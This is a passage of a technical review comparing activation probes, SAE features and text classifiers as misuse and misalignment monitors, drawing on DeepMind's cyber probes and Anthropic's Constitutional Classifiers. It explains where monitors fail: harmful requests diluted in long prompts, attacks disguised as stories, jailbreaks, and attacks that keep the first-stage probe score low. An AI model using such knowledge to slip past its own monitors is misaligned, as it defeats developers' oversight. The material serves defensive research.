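Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, before the harmful finetuning. They compared feature strengths in the original and finetuned models to find candidates, then artificially increased these in the original model. Increasing feature number 10 had the strongest effect in making the model's answers misaligned.

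In the base model's training data, the feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In a public collection of real chats, it activated most strongly on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, especially by persuading the model to play a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. This label is better supported than most because they examined two very different sources of text and showed that the feature changes the model's behaviour.

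The paper reports that the feature can predict whether a finetuned model will become misaligned. Judging a whole model from many answers is much easier than judging a single message. Suppose that a feature's average strength on each answer is 0.3 standard deviations higher in misaligned models, and that answers vary independently. The AUROC for single answers is then only 0.58, and an alarm with an FPR of 1% would catch about 2% of answers from misaligned models. But if an auditor averages 400 answers per model, the random variation shrinks by a factor of 20. The difference becomes six standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the two averages misjudges about one model in 740.

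The toxic persona feature may separate single answers much better than this, but even perfect separation of models wouldn't show that it does. The examples that activate it most strongly resemble a villain's dialogue, so a novelist asking for help with such dialogue could trigger a false alarm.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, shows how much this kind of search relies on human judgement. It sets up its comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the finetuning cancel out, then takes the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most for each subject. From these, the researchers selected features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned harmful content, manipulation, mockery or attempts to remove safeguards, and those that ranked highly for several subjects. This approach suits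 explaining a known kind of misalignment, but it could discard features involved in a new kind, since their descriptions might sound harmless.

### Discovery and continuous monitoring

The main advantage of an SAE in these audits is that people can use it to find concepts they hadn't thought of. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to name a concept before collecting examples of it. The features don't need to be very accurate either, because an irrelevant one only wastes the auditors' time. A list of ten is useful even if only one feature leads to a real problem. The auditors can then test that feature with experiments that would be far too slow to run on every message. SAE features have proved useful for finding flaws in datasets for much the same reason.

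A monitor detects a concept that someone has already chosen, so the ability of SAE features to suggest new concepts doesn't help it. It also has no researcher to discard irrelevant alarms, so it should be judged by how many harmful messages it catches at a threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms. The audits didn't set out to measure this, and none of them applied a fixed threshold to a random sample of users' conversations. They mostly used staged tests and training transcripts, in which suspicious behaviour is probably much more common than in ordinary use.

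The false positive rate would be fairly easy to measure. If a detector raised no alarms on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless messages, a developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%.

The rate of missed cases is harder to measure because it requires confirmed cases collected without using the feature. Suppose auditors use a feature to check 3,000 transcripts for concealment and find none. If the feature detects every case, they can be 95% confident that concealment occurs in fewer than about one transcript in 1,000. If it detects only one case in ten, the limit rises to about one in 100, and they can't tell from the audit alone which limit applies.

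## Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

A misuse monitor has to apply a fixed threshold to ordinary users' messages, which none of those audits did. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026 they reported that their findings had informed the misuse probes Google runs in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design Google deployed or how often it raises false alarms on live traffic.

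Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked may be a student, and someone who asks for a list of vulnerabilities in code may be its developer. Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several codebases, and an attacker can put a single harmful request anywhere in the prompt. Probes trained on short prompts mostly failed on prompts of this length.

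### Why long inputs defeat simple pooling

Take a linear probe with mean pooling and a document of 100,000 tokens. Fifty tokens ask for malware and score +10 each. The other 99,950 are harmless code and score −1 each. The average is

(50 × 10 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −0.99

The same document without the request would score −1. Scores probably vary much more among harmless documents than between these two versions, so no threshold would reliably catch the attack.

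Long texts also dilute an attention probe's score, as in the earlier example of a four-token threat. To give these 50 tokens half the total weight, the probe would have to give each one about 2,000 times the weight of a harmless token. In a 1,000-token prompt, 19 times would be enough, so a probe trained on short prompts doesn't learn to weight such tokens heavily enough for long ones.

Maximum pooling avoids dilution, because the highest score stays at 10 however long the document is. The risk is then false alarms. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A 1,000-token message has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, which may be acceptable. But DeepMind's long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length the chance is

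1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

if the errors are independent. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to coincide, which lowers the figure, but the error rate per token still has to be extremely low.

The same problem should affect SAE probes that use each feature's maximum over all tokens, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did. A feature that is active on one harmless token in 100,000 would be active somewhere in almost every 900,000-token prompt, so merely finding it active would be almost no evidence of misuse. Kramár and colleagues didn't test SAE probes, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

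### MultiMax and rolling windows

The DeepMind designs keep most of the attention probe and change how it combines tokens. A small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with its own value vector vₕ. The MultiMax probe takes the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the text and adds these up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The other design averages over a few neighbouring tokens before it takes a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text. For the window ending at token t, each head computes

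sₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

Both sums cover only the ten tokens in the window, and the head's score is the highest sₜ in the text. Harmless text outside the window therefore can't dilute an attack. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used a similar rule without the attention weights.

The window also reduces the effect of a stray token. If one harmless token scores 10 and its nine neighbours score −1, the window scores 0.1 when all ten count equally, whereas maximum pooling would give 10. The window helps less if the query q gives the stray token more weight. If that token counts 20 times as much as each neighbour, the window scores 6.6.

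These probes are cheap to run on long inputs. Even a plain attention probe doesn't need to go back over the text when a new token arrives. For each head, it stores the current average A and the total weight Z. A new token with weight a and value v raises Z by a and changes the average to

A + (a / Z)(v − A)

The monitor can then discard the token's activation. The rolling version stores the weights and values of the last ten tokens, plus the highest window score so far.

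### Test sets and error weights

In their appendix, Kramár and colleagues count 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data. They included no long prompts because they wanted to know whether a better probe design could replace resource-intensive training on them. All the test sets differ in some way from the training data.

| Test set | Listed size | Stated weight |
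|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 33,132 | 50 |
| Long prompts made from ordinary coding requests and related code | 812 | 50 |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions, in one turn or several | Not listed | 2 |
| Short attacks | 918 | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | 320 | 5 |
| Attacks placed in long code | 1,718 | 5 |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 5 |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 431 | 5 |

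The main measure is a weighted average of the error rates on these sets, which are false positive rates for harmless prompts and false negative rates for attacks. Mistakes on ordinary requests have the largest weight because nearly all real traffic is harmless. False alarms on cybersecurity questions have the smallest weight because the researchers consider occasional mistakes there acceptable. For each probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data.

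The published totals don't match these weights. They can be reproduced from the error rates in the paper's main results table if a missed attack has a weight of 2, but not 5. A false alarm rate on ordinary requests therefore seems to count 25 times as much in the totals as an equal rate of missed attacks, not ten times as stated.

### Results on long prompts and overall

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the best validation score. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the conversation.

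| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
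| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

In the paper's results, the plain attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. The paper introduces MultiMax to fix the opposite problem, that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs. MultiMax itself had a problem with false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

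Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. The activations for all the long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that moved them in and out. The rolling probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

It is hard to say whether the selected probe or the attention probe trained on long prompts is better on long attacks. The researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, and the reported percentages match a test set of 231. If that is the right size, the selected probe missed seven attacks and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed about three, a difference too small to mean much. The plain attention probe missed about 203, so changing the pooling rule clearly helped.

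In the paper's results table, the version of the rolling probe that uses MultiMax pooling at test time has an error of 2.50%, which beats only the smallest language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 3.71%. The paper says in its text, however, that this probe outperforms all the language models. Recalculating the totals with the stated weight of 5 gives about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for this probe and 4.2% for both Pro and the selected probe, so Flash still ranks first.

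The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues give them a fifth of their usual weight, and two rolling probes then beat all the Gemini models, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro. The probes benefit partly because the researchers can choose new thresholds for them, while the Gemini classifiers only answer yes or no. The selected probe's error is low in this setting because it raises fewer false alarms, but it misses 10% of the long attacks, more than three times as many as with the usual weight.

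Even with the usual weights, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Flash flagged 0.3%. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, that would be about 7,000 false alarms for the probe and 3,000 for Flash. Neither would be precise enough for its flags alone to justify suspending an account.

Every method is still weak at detecting disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%.

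The team also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax-like rules on its own. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. The search scored designs partly on long prompts, so the final design's success on long prompts is slightly less impressive than the rolling probe's.

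Long inputs seem to be the main reason for preferring the new designs. On nine general classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, where the training and test data come from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. Its median AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression. On a task about everyday morality it reached 0.94, while the simpler attention probe in the original study reached 0.86. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the small neural network in front of the attention step might explain the improvement.

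### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

A probe and a language model make different mistakes, so combining them can be better than using either alone. In DeepMind's cascade, the probe scores every prompt, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- At or below the lower threshold, the monitor treats the prompt as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as an attack.
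- Between them, it sends the prompt to a Gemini classifier and uses its answer.

Suppose the thresholds are −2 and 5. A request to sort a list scores −6 and needs no further check. A request for working ransomware scores 8 and triggers an alarm immediately. A request to test a login page for weaknesses scores 1, which falls between the thresholds, so Gemini classifies it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes a cascade, in which the first stage is a linear probe and the second combines a probe with a text classifier.

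The two thresholds can be at different distances from the probe's usual decision point. Kramár and colleagues start with Gemini classifying every prompt. They then calculate how the weighted error would change if the probe instead labeled the lowest-scoring prompts harmless or the highest-scoring prompts attacks. These groups don't overlap, so each threshold can move separately. At each step, they give the probe the group that adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Some steps reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies prompts that Gemini gets wrong.

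A company might need to switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget. The researchers point out that attackers could exploit this by repeating a request until it gets through. The lowest-error policy always needs just one fixed pair, so it doesn't have this weakness.

When the selected probe was combined with Flash, error was lowest with about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, and it was lower than for either alone. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from Flash. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every Flash call costs the same, that cascade sends only about 2% of prompts to Flash, so the figure probably describes a cheaper setting than the one with the lowest error. An appendix gives the share for the lowest-error setting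 as about 3% rather than 8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The error bars are wide, and those of most settings overlap. A probe's error bars show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. They leave out the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, which is what Flash's error bars show. The researchers also plotted the cascade's results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes its best setting look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

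The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash, it would avoid more than nine in ten calls to Flash. The share of uncertain prompts could be different in real traffic, because this test has far more attacks and cybersecurity questions than ordinary use.

### Full transformer layers over activations

The attention probe is a very small part of a transformer. It has one fixed query per head, so each token's weight depends on that token's own activation. In self-attention, every token has its own query and can gather information from other tokens before the detector pools the results. A full transformer layer adds a small neural network after self-attention. Several groups have built detectors from such layers, but few have compared them with an attention probe.

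Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) made the most direct comparison in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*. They left the monitored model unchanged and trained detectors on its activations from all layers and tokens. Each detector combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers. They compared three ways of combining: taking an average or maximum, an attention gate that learns one weight per token, and multi-head self-attention. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for recognising toxic or harmful prompts.

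| Test | Monitored model | Average or maximum | Attention gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |

The self-attention detector scored highest in every comparison, and its lead was largest on datasets it hadn't been trained on. On WildGuardMix it almost matched WildGuard, a separate text classifier with 7 billion parameters, which scored 88.9. But the self-attention detector for Llama has up to 35 million weights, about 350 times as many as the gate.

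The gate is also weaker than the attention probes in the DeepMind study. Meyoyan and Del Corro limit each token's attention score to between −1 and 1 before turning the scores into weights, so one token can count at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as another. In the earlier example of a four-token threat in a 200-token message, the gate could give the threat at most 13% of the weight, while the attention probe gave it 75%. An ordinary attention probe might have closed part of the gap.

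In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic instead retrained a copy of the monitored model's last layer to classify prompts about biological weapons. The copy uses activations that the model has already computed, so the monitor adds only about one layer of computation. They measured how many attacks each detector caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

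The retrained layer did about as well as a separate text classifier that uses a quarter as much compute as the monitored model. The best linear probes performed better than a classifier using about 2% as much compute as the monitored model, but worse than one using about 9%. One of these probes also used a question appended to the prompt, as in OpenAI's prompted probing, so the appended question alone doesn't explain the retrained layer's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear improvement over retraining one.

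This suggests that a detector doesn't need a deep stack of layers. The comparison doesn't show that a detector needs a full layer, because it doesn't include an attention probe. The retrained layer also starts with weights from a large language model, unlike a new transformer layer, and the researchers trained it on about 70,000 prompts.

Work on detecting false answers has the same gap. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on activations from all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B to detect answers that a given passage didn't support. These transformers did better than two small neural networks that averaged over tokens. An attention probe also avoids plain averaging, so it might have done equally well. The transformers were fast enough for practical use, taking under 7 milliseconds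 per answer, compared with more than 4 seconds to generate one. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses one or two transformer layers to combine activations from different layers of the model.

A full transformer may be more useful when the detector has to produce a result for every token, as GAVEL's does. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a four-layer transformer to mark which tokens belong together as a name or other entity, and simple attention probes to classify whole spans of text. Marking tokens requires comparing each one with its neighbours, which an attention probe with a fixed query can't do.

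Long prompts would be difficult for the larger designs. Self-attention compares each token with many others, so unless its range is limited, doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation, while an attention probe's computation only doubles. Meyoyan and Del Corro's detector also takes an average or maximum after self-attention, which could bring back the dilution or the false alarms described above. For million-token prompts, a rolling attention probe is the safer choice until someone tests a transformer-based classifier on them.

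### A probe that does more work on harder inputs

A cascade doesn't have to include a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a single probe that can stop early on easy prompts and do more computation on hard ones. It starts with a linear probe on the average activation z and adds terms of increasing order:

score = b + w · z + Σᵣ λ₂ᵣ (u₂ᵣ · z)² + Σᵣ λ₃ᵣ (u₃ᵣ · z)³ + …

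The version they tested goes up to the fifth order, with 64 directions u in each sum. Higher orders let the probe respond to combinations of components, while a linear probe can only add up their separate effects. For example, if u · z is z₁ + z₂, its square is z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², and the middle term is large only when both components are.

Oldfield and colleagues train the probe one order at a time, starting with the linear part and fixing each order's weights before training the next. This makes the probe usable at every stopping point. When they trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable. The monitor converts the score into a probability after each order and stops if the result is clear enough. With a margin of 0.1, it would stop at a probability of 0.95 but add the next terms at 0.6.

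On harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, the full probe's F1 score was slightly higher than the linear probe's on all four monitored models. F1 rose from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B, from 86.7 to 88.1 on GPT-OSS-20B and from 83.2 to 84.5 on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it hardly changed. For certain kinds of harm on certain models, accuracy improved by as much as 10%. Stopping the probe early often gave about the same F1 score as running it in full, and on average took little more computation than a linear probe.

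The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is much larger. On Gemma, the full probe scored 98.3 on validation prompts taken from the training set and 88.9 on the official test set. The linear probe fell slightly more, from 97.8 to 88.0. Better training data might therefore help more than higher-order terms.

Stopping early also saves little money here, because the full probe needs 257 dot products per message, a negligible amount of computation compared with running the language model. DeepMind's cascade saves far more because its second step is a call to Gemini. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a last step after their probe. They would also have to change the pooling for long prompts, because the probe averages the activations before it computes the terms.

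Oldfield and colleagues present the probe as easier to interpret than a neural network because its users can calculate how much each pair of activation components contributes to the score. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to the second order was 18.11, and the strongest pairs shown contributed about 0.005 each. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from these pairs, which they acknowledge have no obvious meaning to people. They propose using SAE features as inputs instead. A second-order term for "threaten" and "payment tools" would then raise the score when both features are active, much like an AND in a GAVEL rule.

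## Anthropic's combination of probes and text classifiers

Google DeepMind compared its probes with language models that it had prompted, but not finetuned, to classify conversations. Finetuned models should be harder to beat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic tested its probe against two language models finetuned as text classifiers. All three detectors look for conversations in which a user gets help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

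### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's earlier system, from January 2025, used only text classifiers. To build it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each category. The researchers varied these by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, then finetuned language models to distinguish permitted from forbidden content. When the policy changes, a developer can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

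One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's reply token by token so it could stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public contest that February, one of 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

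### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The old design had a weakness because the meaning of a reply can depend on the prompt. "Heat it for another ten minutes" could be about bread or a toxin, and a classifier that receives only the reply can't distinguish the two. A classifier that receives only the prompt can also fail, since some prompts look harmless until the model starts to answer them.

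Anthropic therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and reply together and updates its result as the reply grows. In the version the researchers tested, it also made the separate reply classifier unnecessary. Per attempt, paid attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often as with the old design. But the new design cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check every reply.

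Attention has already carried information from the prompt into the monitored model's activations, so a probe on them gets this context without extra computation.

### Training the probe

The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, the model it monitors. At each token, the researchers join the activation vectors from all layers end to end and apply a linear probe to the result. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. Even with all layers, the probe takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 components per layer, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

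The labels came from another classifier. A text classifier that Anthropic had finetuned from Claude Sonnet 4 gave each training exchange a probability of being harmful, and the probe learned to predict that probability. If the text classifier's probability is y and the probe's is p, the loss is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = y. For a borderline exchange with a probability of 0.7, the probe does best by also giving 0.7, whereas a plain label of "harmful" would keep pushing its score up. Here the choice made little difference, because yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Learning from a text classifier's scores could still help a developer who has many real conversations and no labels for them, though the probe would learn the classifier's mistakes too.

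Each label covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to score every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to include something dangerous. If training applied each label equally to every token, it would push the probability for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

To avoid this, the researchers first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score sₜ at each token t. They then weight the loss ℓₜ at each token by how suspicious that token looks:

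loss = Σₜ wₜℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

In an exchange with just three smoothed scores, −4, −3 and 3, the last score gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, compared with 2.4 for a plain average, because the low scores at the start add almost nothing to it. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 for a plain average. This larger penalty for one confident mistake is appropriate because, in use, a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply. The probe also can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless. If it gave −4 to every token of a harmful exchange, the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4.

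Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens did worse.

### How the score changes during a reply

When the probe is in use, the monitor replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number. Each new token, with score z, moves the running score r to

r + α(z − r)

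where α sets how quickly the score reacts. To see what this does, suppose that α is 1/8, that harmless tokens score −4 and dangerous ones 6, and that an alarm goes off above 2. While the reply is harmless, the running score stays at −4. A single stray token that scores 6 raises it to −2.75, and it then falls back. If the reply turns to dangerous instructions, the running score goes

−2.75, −1.66, −0.70, 0.14, 0.87, 1.51, 2.07

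and the alarm goes off at the seventh dangerous token. By then the model has written a few words of the instructions, but not enough to be useful. A smaller α would make stray tokens matter even less but would let more of the dangerous text through before the alarm.

### The probe against text classifiers

The researchers finetuned the larger text classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model about a third of that size. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Then they ran all three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. No exchanges from these people had been used to train the classifiers.

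When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks got past it, fewer than got past the smaller text classifier and slightly more than got past the larger one. Linear probes did much better here than in the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues, where the best probes did worse than a mid-sized text classifier. The new training method may explain the improvement, but the two studies used different models and data, and the earlier probes received only the prompt.

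Although the refusal rates were matched, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Few people in WildChat ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so a detector can do well there and still often flag biologists' harmless requests. The same concern applies to tests of GAVEL's rules and ShieldGemma on unrelated harmless text.

The exchanges were also no longer than 20,000 tokens, so the results are little evidence of how the probes would perform on million-token prompts, where DeepMind's simpler probes failed. The comparison included no attention probe or SAE probe, so it can't show whether either would have outperformed the linear one.

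### Why combining them helped

The researchers combined detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores, and reset the threshold each time to keep refusals at 0.1%. The probe together with the larger text classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though it takes more compute.

Combining two equally accurate detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In this invented example, each detector flags any message that scores above zero and classifies half of all messages correctly.

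| Message | Probe | Text classifier A | Text classifier B | Average of probe and A | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Attack 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Harmless question 1 | 1 | −3 | −4 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Harmless question 2 | −4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |

The average of the probe and A is right about all four messages, while the average of A and B is wrong about the same two messages as before. The first result also depends on each detector's errors being small. If the probe had scored −5 on the second attack, its average with A would have been −1, and the attack would have got through.

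Real detectors fall between these extremes. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, and their scores are normally distributed around their averages. If the variation is identical in both, averaging their scores still catches 90%. If the variation has a correlation of 0.5, the average catches 97.5%, and if it is independent, the average catches 99.9%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe and the larger text classifier were less similar in how they ranked the attacks than the two text classifiers were, which fits this explanation. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. But equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the larger classifier, so this probably matters little.

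It is less clear why the probe makes different mistakes. In its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic says that the probe seems to pick up things that the text classifier can't, and that internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. The first claim might be true only because the probe uses Claude Sonnet 4 and the text classifier uses Claude Haiku 4.5. One could test this by finetuning a text classifier from Sonnet 4 and checking whether its errors resemble the probe's. If they do, the benefit comes from using a second model, and activations need not contain anything that a reader of the text would miss.

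The second claim is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked. We can't tell from the 7,000 exchanges whether probes do worse, because the exchanges are a fixed set that nobody designed to beat this probe.

### The system in production

Anthropic's final design is a cascade like DeepMind's, but the probe keeps a vote after it has called in the text classifier. The probe, now trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is

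0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The probe can't block a reply by itself, but an attack that keeps the probe's score low will never reach the text classifier.

The table compares this design with its predecessors. A "serious weakness" in the table means an attack that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

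| System | Relative compute | Refusals in real traffic | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Using a probe as the first stage saves a large amount of compute. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage used 77% of the compute because it ran on all traffic. The second stage ran on about 10% of traffic and used 6.4 of the 27.8 points. The probe uses almost no compute and sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which reduces the 6.4 points to about 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

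Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but it uses the 0.38 points published in 2025 as the baseline, which makes the improvement sound more impressive than it is. The team's later version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both text-only systems with exchange classifiers refused less than the one with the probe. Each system also ran on different traffic, so small differences may mean nothing.

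A rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals in a million exchanges, is still very low for a monitor that handles all of a model's traffic. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, and the system caught all of them, one refusal in five would be justified. For DeepMind's selected probe used alone, the figure would be about one in 70.

The attackers' results are encouraging, but they found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, which is too few for a firm comparison. If the new system were no better than the 2025 design, the expected number would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the single exchange classifier, the expected number would be 1.8, so finding one is no evidence of improvement. The researchers also changed the rewards, replaced half the questions and guarded different models between rounds. It is reasonable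 to conclude that the new system is about as robust as the ones that use more compute, but not that it is more robust.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. Nobody found one for the cascade of two text classifiers either, until experts outside the reward programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

Failures can also come from the software around a detector. In tests of the 2025 prototype, a bug let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its reply. A detector's error rate also covers only the conversations it checks. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months.

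### Probes in later system cards

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyber misuse. According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to a finetuned language model, and the decision to block depends on both results. The training data emphasises long tasks by AI agents because Anthropic thinks these can enable widespread abuse. For chemical and biological weapons, the card's summary lists "real-time classifier guards" without describing their design.

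When the cyber classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. A false alarm then gives the user a weaker answer rather than a refusal, so a company can accept the extra false alarms that come with a lower threshold.

How often safety classifiers trigger depends heavily on what the policy prohibits. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards block. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that on FrontierBench, a capability benchmark, safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5. The relaxed policy presumably accounts for much of the difference, and neither figure measures how many of the alarms were mistakes.

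### One score for a whole policy

The system is good at detecting whether an exchange breaks the policy on weapons, but unlike a GAVEL rule, it doesn't identify the concepts behind an alarm. A reviewer could look up the token at which the score passed the threshold, but would have to work out from the text whether the problem was acquiring a chemical, purifying it or producing more of it. These are separate categories in the constitution, but training merges them into one label.

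A company that changed its policy to permit one category and keep blocking the others would have to relabel examples and retrain the detectors, because it could not switch off part of the score. The constitution makes this fairly quick.

Anthropic uses somewhat finer categories for cyber misuse. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company's probes monitor three categories of use, one of which it prohibits outright. These are still policy categories, much broader than GAVEL's "payment tools".

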